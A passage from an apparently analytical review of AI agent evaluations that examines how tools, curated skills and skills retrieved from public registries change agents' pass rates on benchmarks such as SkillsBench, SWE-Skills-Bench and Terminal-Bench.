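Another approach leaves the tool in place and asks what each call contributed. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the *marginal tool utility* of a call as the change it makes to the probability that the agent will solve the task. If pᵢ is that probability after call number i, the call's utility is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

These differences sum to the last probability in the run minus the first. Estimating each difference properly requires restarting the agent many times from every point in the run. Iskandar and Gamez instead asked another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each call had raised the probability. A tool's total is the number of its calls that the judge found useful minus the number it did not find useful.

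The judge was then checked by removing tools. The agent had to fix 25 software bugs and could consult system logs, the developers' chat and their issue tickets. The judge's totals for the logs were +25 with GPT-5.3-Codex and +5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The totals for chat and tickets were all between −17 and −35.

| Information available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
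| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The results match the direction the judge predicted, but the evidence is weak. Removing the logs reduced the number of tasks solved by three or four out of 25, and nobody removed the chat and the tickets separately. Counting calls also ignores how much each one helped or hurt. If an agent makes nine useless log searches and finds the decisive error message on the tenth, the logs get a total of −8, even though the agent would have failed without them.

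All three tools only return information, so an agent without them can still make the same changes to files. Iskandar and Gamez did not remove the tools that change files, because they suspected that the agent couldn't finish any task without them.

### Tools that contain the analysis

A tool can also do much of the analysis for the agent. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, tested this on root-cause analysis, which means finding the part of a computer system that caused a failure. They used 375 failures from three online systems of 12 to 64 services each. Some of their tools only fetch measurements. Others analyse the measurements, for instance by flagging unusual values. The rest run complete diagnostic methods and return a ranked list of suspected causes. In the baseline, the agent had none of these tools and wrote its own analysis code in Python.

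The table shows how often, in percent, four Qwen models named the right service first. The last column gives the share of runs that used a diagnostic tool when one was available.

| Model | Python only | Fetch | Fetch and analyse | Fetch, analyse and diagnose | Runs using a diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 29.3 | 59.6 | 45.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6 | 45.2 | 49.9 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
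| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 78.0 | 94.0 |

With Python alone, the strongest model beat the smallest by 70.6 points. With tools for fetching and analysis, the gap was 4.4 points. A league table based on the second setup would make the two models look almost equal, because the tools supply the analysis that Qwen3-8B can't write for itself. Qwen3.7-Plus can write it, and lost ground when ready-made tools replaced Python. (It did get better at naming the type of fault, from 41.4% with Python to 49.0% with the full set, so the ranking of toolsets depends on the question.)

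Qwen3-8B scored 13.9 points lower with the diagnostic tools, although it used them in fewer than 1% of runs. The longer list of tools seems to have caused the drop, since the model's runs grew longer and contained more invalid actions. Removing a tool can therefore change the score of an agent that never calls it, much as a skill's listing in the prompt may affect an agent that never opens the skill.

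A tool's contribution also depends on what else the agent has. For Qwen3.7-Plus, adding the analysis tools to the fetching tools raised accuracy by 11.3 points, but adding them to the diagnostic tools lowered it by 4.6 points, from 82.8% to 78.2%. The top suspect was the same in 99.9% of the paired runs that produced one, so the diagnosis had not got worse. But the agent had competing evidence, and it abandoned a correct suspect in 9.3% of runs, up from 4.2%. The analysis tools therefore have no single contribution, though Shapley values, a method for sharing out credit, can average their effect over the possible combinations of tools.

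Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, varied the author of the tools. They had three models write shortcuts for web agents, such as a function that performs a search in one step, and gave them to agents of different strength. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the success rates in percent were:

| Agent's model | No shortcuts | Written by GPT-4o | Written by GPT-5-mini | Written by GPT-5 |
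|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17.5 | 24.6 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 47.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 48.2 |

The weakest model gained from every model's shortcuts, and it gained more the stronger the model that wrote them. GPT-5 scored about ten points lower with shortcuts from GPT-4o. These results come from one website, but Lou and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second site with another set of tools. They describe it as a transfer of ability from strong models to weak ones. If so, part of GPT-5-nano's score with GPT-5's shortcuts reflects GPT-5's ability.

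By contrast, when Lou and colleagues gave agents human-written functions that communicate directly with a website's server, all five models they tested gained between 12.4 and 19.6 points across five sites. GPT-5 rose from 36.5% to 49.9%. Lou and colleagues attribute the gains to the functions' reliability and broad coverage of what each site can do. A strong model may learn little from another model's instructions for clicking through a page, but it can still benefit from functions that bypass the page.

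## The gain from skills chosen by people

Skills from people who know the task can help agents much more than shortcuts written by other models, which did little for the strongest web agents. In SkillsBench, skills from people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but a benchmark built around public programming skills found an average gain of only 0.3 points. Much of the difference comes from how each team chose its tasks and skills.

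### SkillsBench

The maintainers accepted 87 of the 400 tasks submitted by 142 volunteers. Each submission included instructions, input files, a working solution, a test script and skills for the job. The accepted tasks range from filling in court forms to estimating flood risk from river measurements. The contributors estimated that 53 would take a specialist one to four hours without AI, and that 28 would take longer.

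Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness. Each pairing attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs. In the curated arm, the task's own skills were installed, but the instructions never mentioned them, so the agent had to decide whether to open one. The table shows ten of the pairings. The last column gives the share of curated runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's skills. Gemini CLI is Google's harness.

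| Model | Harness | No skills (%) | Curated (%) | Gain (points) | Opened a skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | +25.7 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | +24.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | +19.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | +19.7 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | +15.8 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | +18.2 | 68.2 |
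| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | +11.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | +8.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 41.1 | 48.2 | +7.1 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | +4.1 | 46.4 |

All 18 pairings improved, but stronger models didn't consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest unaided score and gained the least, perhaps because it opened a skill in fewer than half of its runs and couldn't always carry out the procedure when it did. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash started above 40% and also gained little. Within OpenHands, models in between gained the most, namely GLM 5.1, MiniMax M3 (+23.3) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (+23.2).

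The gain from skills can vary a lot with the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in Claude Code and OpenHands are within a point of each other, but skills added 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. The agent opened the skills slightly more often in OpenHands, so unopened skills can't explain the smaller gain there. The unrelated skills that come with OpenHands may have interfered. The agent may also have stopped too early in OpenHands, but nobody has tested that. With skills available, its average token use per run fell from 1.8 million to 1.1 million in OpenHands, while in Claude Code it rose from about 4.3 million to 6.4 million (both Claude Code counts are approximate).

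The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 18.9 in cybersecurity and 9.7 in mathematics. These averages cover only 14, 7 and 8 tasks respectively, and gains vary far more between tasks than between domains. The pass rate rose by an average of 67 points on the ten tasks that improved most. Those ten account for 46% of the benchmark's total gain, and the other 77 tasks improved by about 10 points on average. Four of the ten are in natural science, which explains much of that domain's lead.

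### The number and length of skills

Tasks with many skills, or very long ones, gained less:

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | No skills (%) | Curated (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 32.2 | 50.2 | +18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 34.4 | 53.4 | +19.0 |
| Four or more | 21 | 34.8 | 44.9 | +10.1 |
| Shortest quarter by length | 22 | 37.6 | 56.6 | +19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8 | 41.2 | +21.5 |
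| Longer half, except the longest 5% | 38 | 39.3 | 53.8 | +14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3 | 40.0 | +0.7 |

Li and colleagues take this as a reason to keep skills few and focused. That may be good advice, but the table is weak evidence for it because each row contains different tasks. They did not compare a short and a long skill on the same task. A task that needs five skills is probably more complicated than one that needs a single skill. The bottom row also contains only five tasks.

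*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* has a better test, because it kept the skills fixed and changed only the instructions for using them. On 41 SkillsBench tasks with at least three skills each, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 44.7% without skills, 52.0% with the skills and a general request to use them, and 58.5% with an added plan that listed the skill to use at each step and the intermediate file to pass on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenClaw harness scored 35.0%, 39.8% and 51.2% under the same three conditions. On the 11 tasks with five or six skills, the plan raised scores by 21 to 27 points over the general request, depending on the model and harness.

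So at least part of the weak result for large sets of skills comes from the agent's difficulty in coordinating them. But the researchers wrote a plan for each task after reading its description, so the agent also got more human help with the task itself.

### The February figures

People still quote the first version of SkillsBench, released in February 2026, which reported an average gain of 16.2 points, with gains of 51.9 in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing. The average score rose from 24.3% to 40.6%. That version covered 84 tasks and seven pairings of model and harness, with each model run only in its maker's harness. The models, the harnesses and some of the tasks have since changed, so it is partly luck that the newer gain, 16.6 points, is so close.

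The domain figures are out of date. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, points out that the healthcare result rests on two tasks and that manufacturing had only three. The current version has eight domains instead of eleven. It puts both healthcare tasks, one on laboratory units and one on protein measurements, under natural science, and groups the manufacturing tasks with energy and control engineering.

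Results for single tasks also changed between versions. Skills for building a spreadsheet pivot table added 85.7 points in the February paper and 38.9 in the current version. The February paper also reported that skills lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks. One of those scores fell by 39.3 points, but that task is no longer in the benchmark.

### Public skills for programming

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started with 98 public skills for software development and wrote ten programming jobs to test each one. The jobs were set in real code repositories and based on what the skill is meant to help with. They ran every job with and without the skill on four pairings of model and harness, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. Agents passed an average of 76.9% of a job's automatic checks with the skill, compared with 76.6% without it.

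Four of the 98 skills helped by a statistically significant amount, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. The best skill, for a configuration library called Viper, added 17.7 points, and the worst, for asynchronous programming in Python, subtracted 17.0. At a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results among 98 skills, so the smaller effects, such as the 3.2 points added by the fourth skill counted as helpful, deserve little trust. The best and worst results look reliable because they held in all four pairings. The Viper skill added 10.3 to 22.0 points, and the Python skill subtracted 16.1 to 18.6.

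Han and colleagues argue that a skill's value depends on the agent that uses it. With the same model, Kimi K2.6, the measured effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign between Codex and Claude Code. But each job ran only once per condition, and when most effects are near zero, many signs will flip by chance. Some estimates also changed greatly between versions of the paper, which is another reason for caution. An earlier version reported a gain of 14.3 points from a skill for GitLab pipelines and a loss of 9.1 from one for the networking tool Linkerd. Both are now +0.8, though the scoring and the models also changed between versions.

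Several differences help explain why SkillsBench found so much more:

- The SkillsBench maintainers ran candidate tasks with and without skills, and rejected those that agents could solve without guidance. Han and colleagues kept jobs whether or not the skill made a difference.
- Unaided agents already passed 76.6% of the checks in SWE-Skills-Bench, which leaves less to gain. Even so, the skills recovered only about 1.5% of the missing points, against 25.5% in SkillsBench.
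- Models know a great deal about programming from their training. In the February version of SkillsBench, software engineering had the smallest gain of any domain, at 4.5 points.

### How a skill helps

In most runs researchers have examined closely, a successful skill supplied a step that the agent would otherwise have left out or got wrong. In the SkillsBench flood task, the agent must identify which river stations are at risk. Without skills, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of attempts. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that names the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and gives the function calls to fit it.

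With a skill, agents' score on a factory-scheduling task rose from 0% to 55.6%. Unaided agents produced schedules that ignored machine maintenance, and the skill explains how to include maintenance constraints in the problem. On a pivot-table task, unaided agents loaded the data correctly but rearranged it by hand because they didn't know how to create a real pivot table in code.

The Viper skill worked similarly. Agents used the Viper library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 without it. Without the skill, they often wrote their own configuration loader, which passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's. On one job, the share of checks passed rose from 26.7% to 93.3% with the skill.

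Sometimes the missing step has little to do with the skill's subject. One skill in SWE-Skills-Bench covers Vitest, a program for running software tests. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex gained 41.3 points from it, mainly because the agent installed the test software and ran the tests, which it had done on four jobs out of ten without the skill. The other three pairings already did this on nine or ten jobs, and the skill brought them no consistent benefit. Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value is the difference between what it gets an agent to do and what the agent would have done anyway. If so, a gain measured on one model can vanish when a newer model takes the step unprompted.

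Li and colleagues also looked for common features among the skills behind the ten largest gains. Some include a working script with sensible settings, so the agent has less to write. Others state the exact file format or property that the test script checks, which is closer to revealing the marking scheme than to teaching a procedure.

### How a skill hurts

A skill can also lead an agent to use a method it handles badly. One SkillsBench task asks for an exam timetable and allows any method, but its skills favour integer programming, a technique that states the problem as equations for a specialised solver. On this task, DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without skills and timed out in all three with them. In one successful run, the agent started from a rough timetable and improved it step by step. In one failed run, it left some coefficients out of its equations, fixed the error, and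 spent the rest of its time debugging the solver.

GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness. Its solver also broke down in one run, but unlike the other model, GPT-5.5 abandoned the skills' advice. It switched to a simpler method, kept the workable timetable it already had and checked the final files. Across the study's nine pairings, the same skills helped some agents and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks, although with only three runs per condition, some of those reversals must be due to chance.

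In their own audit, Li and colleagues found three ways that skills hurt the agent: a heavy procedure displaced a quick solution, a generic recipe replaced a better plan that the agent would have made on its own, or the skill required a solver or framework that the agent couldn't debug. The losses on the tasks they name are small, at most 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so the audit is better evidence of how skills can hurt than of how often they do.

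A ready-made template can do more damage, because the agent may copy details that contradict the task. Han and colleagues describe a job that asked for four workflow files in a folder named "ci". Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for nearly the same kind of file, but with a different folder in its first line. With the skill, the agent used the template's folder and failed 14 of the 16 checks. In 118 pairs of runs, a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more, and in 39 of those the checker reported that the output produced with the skill was missing or in the wrong place.

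### Whether good feedback makes skills unnecessary

Chacko and colleagues argue that good tool feedback can replace a skill. If so, that would explain many of the cases where skills fail to help. Their agent attempted 15 hacking puzzles, three times at each of four levels of written guidance. The guidance ranged from 591 tokens describing the tools to 36,001 tokens of lessons, templates and navigation notes, which were all in the prompt from the start. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts at the lowest level, then 37, 38 and 39 as the guidance increased.

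The difference between top and bottom is 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. That interval includes both zero and 16.6, the average gain in SkillsBench, so the experiment can't show whether the guidance was useless or about as helpful as average, and it doesn't justify concluding that skills don't help. The agent also recovered 40% of the points it was missing, a larger share than the SkillsBench average of 25.5%.

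The feedback explanation therefore needs other evidence. Chacko and colleagues point to healthcare and manufacturing, where they think feedback is poor and where the February version of SkillsBench reported its largest gains, but those gains were measured on only five tasks. The current cybersecurity gain of 18.9 points, slightly above the benchmark's average, comes entirely from two of seven tasks, so it is weak evidence against their explanation. Skills added 81.5 points to detecting an intrusion and 59.3 to auditing software for known weaknesses, while the other five tasks lost almost 2 points on average.

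That split fits the explanation fairly well. An agent that reports an intrusion probably gets little sign of whether its answer is right, whereas an agent repairing a program can run it and see. The flood task fits too, since no error message shows which distribution hydrologists prefer. The Vitest case is evidence against it, because the feedback was available all along and the skill helped by getting the agent to ask for it. Good feedback may replace a skill that explains how to fix mistakes, but make a skill that prompts the agent to check its work more valuable. These patterns were picked out after the fact from a few tasks, so they can't replace the experiment that Chacko and colleagues have proposed.

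### What the curated gain stands for

Before a curated run begins, a person decides that a skill would help, finds or writes a suitable one, and keeps unsuitable ones out of the task's set. The curated gain measures how much the agent improves when given the resulting set.

In SkillsBench, the people who wrote the tasks also supplied the skills, and the critique found one skill written for the exact financial quarters its task asks about. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, while public skills average 6.2. Li and colleagues themselves call this an optimistic scenario, and *SkillsBench Review* suggests that the average gain may be an upper bound on what users would see.

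How well a skill fits the task appears to affect the gain. For the 23 tasks that come with a single skill, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* replaced that skill with the public one that a language model had ranked most relevant. The gain fell from 13.0 points to 5.8 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and from 15.9 to 11.6 for DeepSeek in OpenClaw. For Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode, a gain of 1.4 became a loss of 2.9. The result of a single run can shift a score by 1.4 points, so the sizes of these drops are rough, but the gain fell in all three cases.

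One of the substitutes matched the task's topic but left the agent with most of the work. The task was to clean up laboratory results recorded in mixed units, and the top-ranked skill converts medical units. It works only if the agent already knows which unit each value is in, and working that out was a large part of the problem.

The gain from skills chosen by people may also reflect a change in how the agent works more than in whether it succeeds. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and told the agent that the relevant skills were installed (*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, 2026). A language model graded each result twice, once for completing the task and once for following the skill's conventions, such as using the current name of a command.

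Across the 19 pairings tested by Shaposhnikov and colleagues, the combined score rose by an average of 15.3 points, close to the SkillsBench figure. But the score for following conventions rose by 25.2 points, and the score for completing the task rose by only 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 93.3 for completion without skills. They say a gain of this kind is "expected by construction". It matters to a company that wants its scripts written in a certain way, but most of it isn't evidence that the agent can now do something it couldn't do before.

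Even when skills are well chosen, the curated score may underestimate what an agent could do with expert human help. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did not open the task's skills in almost a third of its SkillsBench runs, and the plans for combining skills raised scores further without changing the skills themselves.

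## What remains when the agent searches an open registry

With a registry, the agent has to find suitable skills itself. It has to *search*, by noticing that a skill might help and writing a query, then *choose* among the results and *load* its choice. The skill's author probably had other work in mind, so the agent also has to *adapt* the procedure to the task.

Agents often skip the search. *SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a search tool and a standing instruction to use it before anything else. The agents searched in roughly 40 to 60% of runs. Repeating the instruction in the task message raised that to 95.5%.

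### Six conditions

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) added these difficulties a few at a time. They collected 34,198 public skills, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates, and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each of six conditions. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

| Condition | Skills available to the agent | Pass rate (%) | Change from the row above (points) |
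|---|---|---|---|
| Forced loading | The curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | |
| Curated | The same skills, which the agent may ignore | 51.2 | −4.2 |
| Distractors | The curated skills plus others from the collection, five in all | 43.5 | −7.7 |
| Retrieved, curated skills in the pool | Five the agent found in the collection | 40.1 | −3.4 |
| Retrieved, curated skills removed | Five the agent found in the collection | 38.4 | −1.7 |
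| No skills | None | 35.4 | −3.0 |

Skills add 20.0 points when the agent is required to load the right ones, and 15.8 points when it is given curated skills and decides for itself whether to load them. When the agent searches the public registry, the gain is 4.7 points if the curated skills are in the pool and 3.0 points if they are not.

The largest loss, 7.7 points, occurred while the agent still had every curated skill. It loaded all of them in 49% of runs when they were the only skills available, but in 31% when they were mixed with distractors. With the curated skills removed from the pool, it opened any skill at all in 16% of runs. If the 3.0-point gain came only from those runs, skills must have raised their pass rate by about 18 points, which is a lot for skills not written for these tasks. The gain could also be due to chance, since it amounts to about eight passes out of 252.

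The agent had to search as a separate step before starting the task, and it had written instructions for using the search engine. The losses therefore include the effects of bad searches, but not of failing to search.

Two other models scored below their no-skill baselines when the curated skills were removed from the pool. Kimi K2.5 scored 19.8%, against a baseline of 21.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 19.7%, against 20.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. They may be right, but the drops amount to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen, so it is safer to conclude that the registry did not measurably improve either model's score. Curated skills had raised Kimi's score by 17.1 points and Qwen's by 11.1.

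The three models also lost their gains at different stages. Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of curated runs, and forcing it to load them all made almost no difference (38.5% against 38.9%). Its main loss, 13.7 points, came when the curated skills were removed from the pool. Qwen lost 9.6 points as soon as it was free to ignore the skills. Each model ran in a different harness, which may explain some of these differences.

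### Why the size of each loss depends on the order

Each loss in the table depends partly on which difficulties the experimenters had already added, so the 7.7-point drop from choosing among distractors and the 3.4-point drop from searching don't measure the effect of each difficulty on its own.

Suppose a skill adds 20 points to an agent's score when the agent has it and loads it. The agent finds the skill half the time, and when it has the skill, it loads it half the time. If the experimenter adds the search first, the gain falls from 20 to 10, and then to 5 when loading becomes optional, so searching seems to account for 10 points of the loss and loading for 5. With the same agent but the opposite order, loading seems to account for 10 points and searching for 5.

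This matters most for the small losses near the bottom of the table. Removing the curated skills from the pool lowered Claude's score by only 1.7 points, but by then Claude was already overlooking many of them. An agent forced to load whatever it found might have lost much more. Liu and colleagues didn't run that condition or several others needed to average the losses over the possible orders.

### How well search works

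Liu and colleagues compared several ways of searching by *recall at five*, the share of a task's curated skills that appear among the first five results. Keyword search looks for matching words. Semantic search converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Hybrid search combines the two. A direct search uses only the task description as its query. In an agentic search, the model writes its own queries, looks at the results and tries again.

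| Search method | Recall at 3 (%) | Recall at 5 (%) | Recall at 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, semantic | 38.1 | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Agentic, keyword | 24.1 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| Agentic, semantic | 56.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Agentic, hybrid, names and descriptions only | 57.7 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Agentic, hybrid, full text as well | 57.3 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

Letting the model rewrite its queries added 18.7 points to recall at three. Still, the best method left about a third of the curated skills out of its top five. (These figures are for Claude. Each model did its own searching in the main experiment.)

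The poor result for keyword search may be due to the search software. Liu and colleagues used the text search built into the SQLite database, which by default returns only entries containing every word of the query. Yang and colleagues searched the same collection with a program that also ranks partial matches, and their recall at five was 39.1% with keywords and 37.9% with embeddings.

Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, tested search on its own, with 4,392 requests and 6,006 skills. The best general-purpose model had a recall at ten of 76.2%, and a model they trained for this reached 93.3%. Requests that needed several skills were much harder. A small general-purpose model found every skill needed for 83.8% of one-skill requests, 25.8% of two-skill requests and 1.8% of three-skill requests. If its chances of finding each skill were independent, it should have found both skills for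 about 70% of the two-skill requests, so a single long query seems to blur different needs together. Training raised the three-skill figure to 42.1%. An agent can also avoid the problem by searching separately for each part of the job, as the instructions from Liu and colleagues recommend.

A language model wrote the requests in SkillRet, and their median length is about 170 words. People often type much less. *SkillReason* (2026) found that two search models trained specifically for skills did worse than one without that training when requests only implied which skill was needed.

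Recall also counts a search as a miss when it returns a different skill that would do the same job. When Kang and colleagues looked for interchangeable skills and counted them as correct, the 19 search systems' scores rose by an average of 3.3 points on a 100-point ranking scale. Low recall can therefore overstate how often the agent finds nothing useful.

Finding the expected skill also doesn't determine whether the agent succeeds. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mixed each task's labelled skills into pools of 5 to 100 skills and let agents use any of them. As the pools grew, the labelled skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used. Yet task success stayed about the same, at 36.4% with the smallest pools and 39.3% with the largest. Related skills may have helped nearly as much as the labelled ones, or skills may have made little difference to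 these tasks.

### A small library and a large one

Yang and colleagues measured how much searching a larger collection lowers an agent's score. Agents worked on 89 SkillsBench tasks and searched either the benchmark's own 192 skills or the roughly 34,000 from Liu and colleagues. The score is the average share of a task's checks that the agent passed.

| Search method | Qwen3.5, 192 skills | Qwen3.5, 34,000 skills | MiniMax M2.7, 192 skills | MiniMax M2.7, 34,000 skills |
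|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.2 | 35.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Keyword | 43.0 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| Semantic, re-sorted by BGE model | 48.0 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 34.6 |
| Semantic, re-sorted by Qwen model | 43.0 | 44.2 | 35.3 | 34.1 |
| Agentic hybrid | 47.0 | 41.7 | 37.8 | 33.5 |
| Agentic hybrid, skills rewritten for the task | 39.7 | 44.2 | 34.4 | 32.9 |

Averaged over the five methods, Qwen gains 8.9 points with the small library and 7.4 with the large one, and MiniMax gains 10.0 and 7.2. Both models kept most of their gain with a library almost 180 times as large, which is more encouraging than Claude's result. The two studies are compatible, because even with the small library's 192 skills the agent has to search and choose, and Claude lost the most when choosing among similar skills.

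The ranking of the search methods deserves little trust. Each score comes from a single run through the tasks, and MiniMax crashed or ran out of time or turns on more than half of them. When the team later reran the BGE method on the large collection with more tasks in parallel, its score fell from 40.9 to 36.0, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between methods.

The differences in cost are clearer. One pass with Qwen on the large collection cost $27.41 without skills, $27.54 with the BGE method, $39.43 with agentic search and $51.30 when the agent also rewrote the skills. Some of the gain from agentic search may therefore come from the extra computation.

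An agent could avoid searching by loading everything, but that wastes tokens and may do harm. In a pilot by Yang and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 38.4 with no skills loaded, 38.7 with all 192, and 48.4 with only the right ones. Loading all 192 used 59% more tokens than loading none.

### When the library has nothing that fits

Skills can help on some tasks even when the registry gain is near zero. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) studied an agent that looks up figures on official websites, such as a European Central Bank exchange rate on a given day. They had GPT-5 turn 50 successful runs into 50 skills, then gave these to an agent running GPT-5-mini. On 100 new tasks, each with a skill known to match, the success rate rose from 41.0% to 49.3% over three runs per task.

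They then ran all 360 benchmark tasks without telling the agent which skill, if any, was right. For 150 of them, the library had a skill made from the same kind of task.

| Skills in the prompt | All 360 tasks (%) | 150 with a match (%) | 210 without a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 44.0 | 16.7 |
| Five retrieved | 28.3 | 48.0 | 14.3 |
| Five random | 24.4 | 41.3 | 12.4 |
| All fifty | 11.4 | 18.0 | 6.7 |

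With the five retrieved skills, the agent solved 102 tasks instead of 101. It solved six more of the tasks that had a matching skill and five fewer of the others. Both changes are small enough to be chance, since each condition ran only once. The 150 matching tasks also include the 50 that the skills came from. But the pattern makes sense, because when a library covers only some of the work, losses elsewhere can offset the gains.

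Another condition gives better evidence that a near match can hurt. The agent was given a single skill and allowed to ignore it. On the tasks without a matching skill, success fell from 16.7% to 11.4% (p = 0.043). Quan and Liu saw runs in which a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after the agent had stopped making progress.

In all these conditions, software picked the skills and pasted their full text into the prompt. The agent never had to search or decide what to load, so a real registry would add those difficulties.

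### Adapting skills to the task

An agent may do better if it rewrites the skills it finds. Liu and colleagues call this refinement. The agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts the task, and judges its own result without access to the test script. It then writes new skills, keeping what helped, correcting what misled it and combining useful parts of different skills. Finally, it attempts the task again with the new skills.

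They tried this on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks written without skills in mind. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Model | Tasks | No skills | Retrieved | Retrieved and refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SkillsBench, curated skills in the pool | 35.4 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 35.4 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
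| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | SkillsBench, curated skills in the pool | 21.8 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 21.8 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | SkillsBench, curated skills in the pool | 20.5 | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 20.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
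| Qwen3.5-397B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 49.1 |

The Terminal-Bench rows are good evidence that public registries can be useful. Claude gained 7.8 points there, although nobody had written a skill for any of the tasks. One task was to split a neural network's calculations across several processors. Claude found two relevant skills, opened only one, and produced code that failed when run on more than one processor. With refinement, it combined one skill's method for splitting the network with a programming pattern from the other, and passed every test.

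However, the refined arm includes a practice attempt that the no-skill arm doesn't get. An agent that practised and took notes without any registry might have improved too, and Liu and colleagues had no arm to test this. Practice alone can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure didn't improve Claude's results on SkillsBench once the curated skills were removed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the retrieved skills covered the tasks. GPT-5.4 rated this coverage on a scale of 1 to 5, and Claude's retrieved skills averaged 4.0 in the two settings where refinement helped and 3.5 where it didn't.

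When the agent improved each skill separately, without seeing the task, Claude gained 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench over plain retrieval. On SkillsBench, it gained 1.9 points with the curated skills in the pool and lost 1.0 without them. Seeing the task therefore seems to account for most of the benefit of refinement.

Kang and colleagues found almost no gain from retrieved skills on the same benchmark. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, five times each, and inserted up to three retrieved skills into the prompt. The pass rate was 65.5% without skills and 65.8% with them, at about 10% lower cost. Their agent without skills scored as high as Liu and colleagues' agent did with retrieval and refinement, so the gap between the two studies' baselines is as large as the whole gain from retrieval and refinement. The studies used different numbers of tasks, which may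 explain part of this gap.

### Later models

No published study seems to have repeated all six conditions with the strongest models of late 2026, but two later experiments cover parts of the sequence.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* replaced the benchmark's own skills with public ones on 23 tasks and told agents to use whatever skill they got. It therefore leaves out most of the loading problem and tests whether a good substitute exists and whether a ranking can find it. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the public skill ranked most relevant scored 42.0%, keeping less than half of the gain from the benchmark's skill. The researchers then reranked the top five candidates by how many of the task's required operations each skill supports. The new top choice scored 46.4%, compared with 49.3% for the benchmark's skill. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw, the new top choice matched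 the benchmark's skill at 44.9%.

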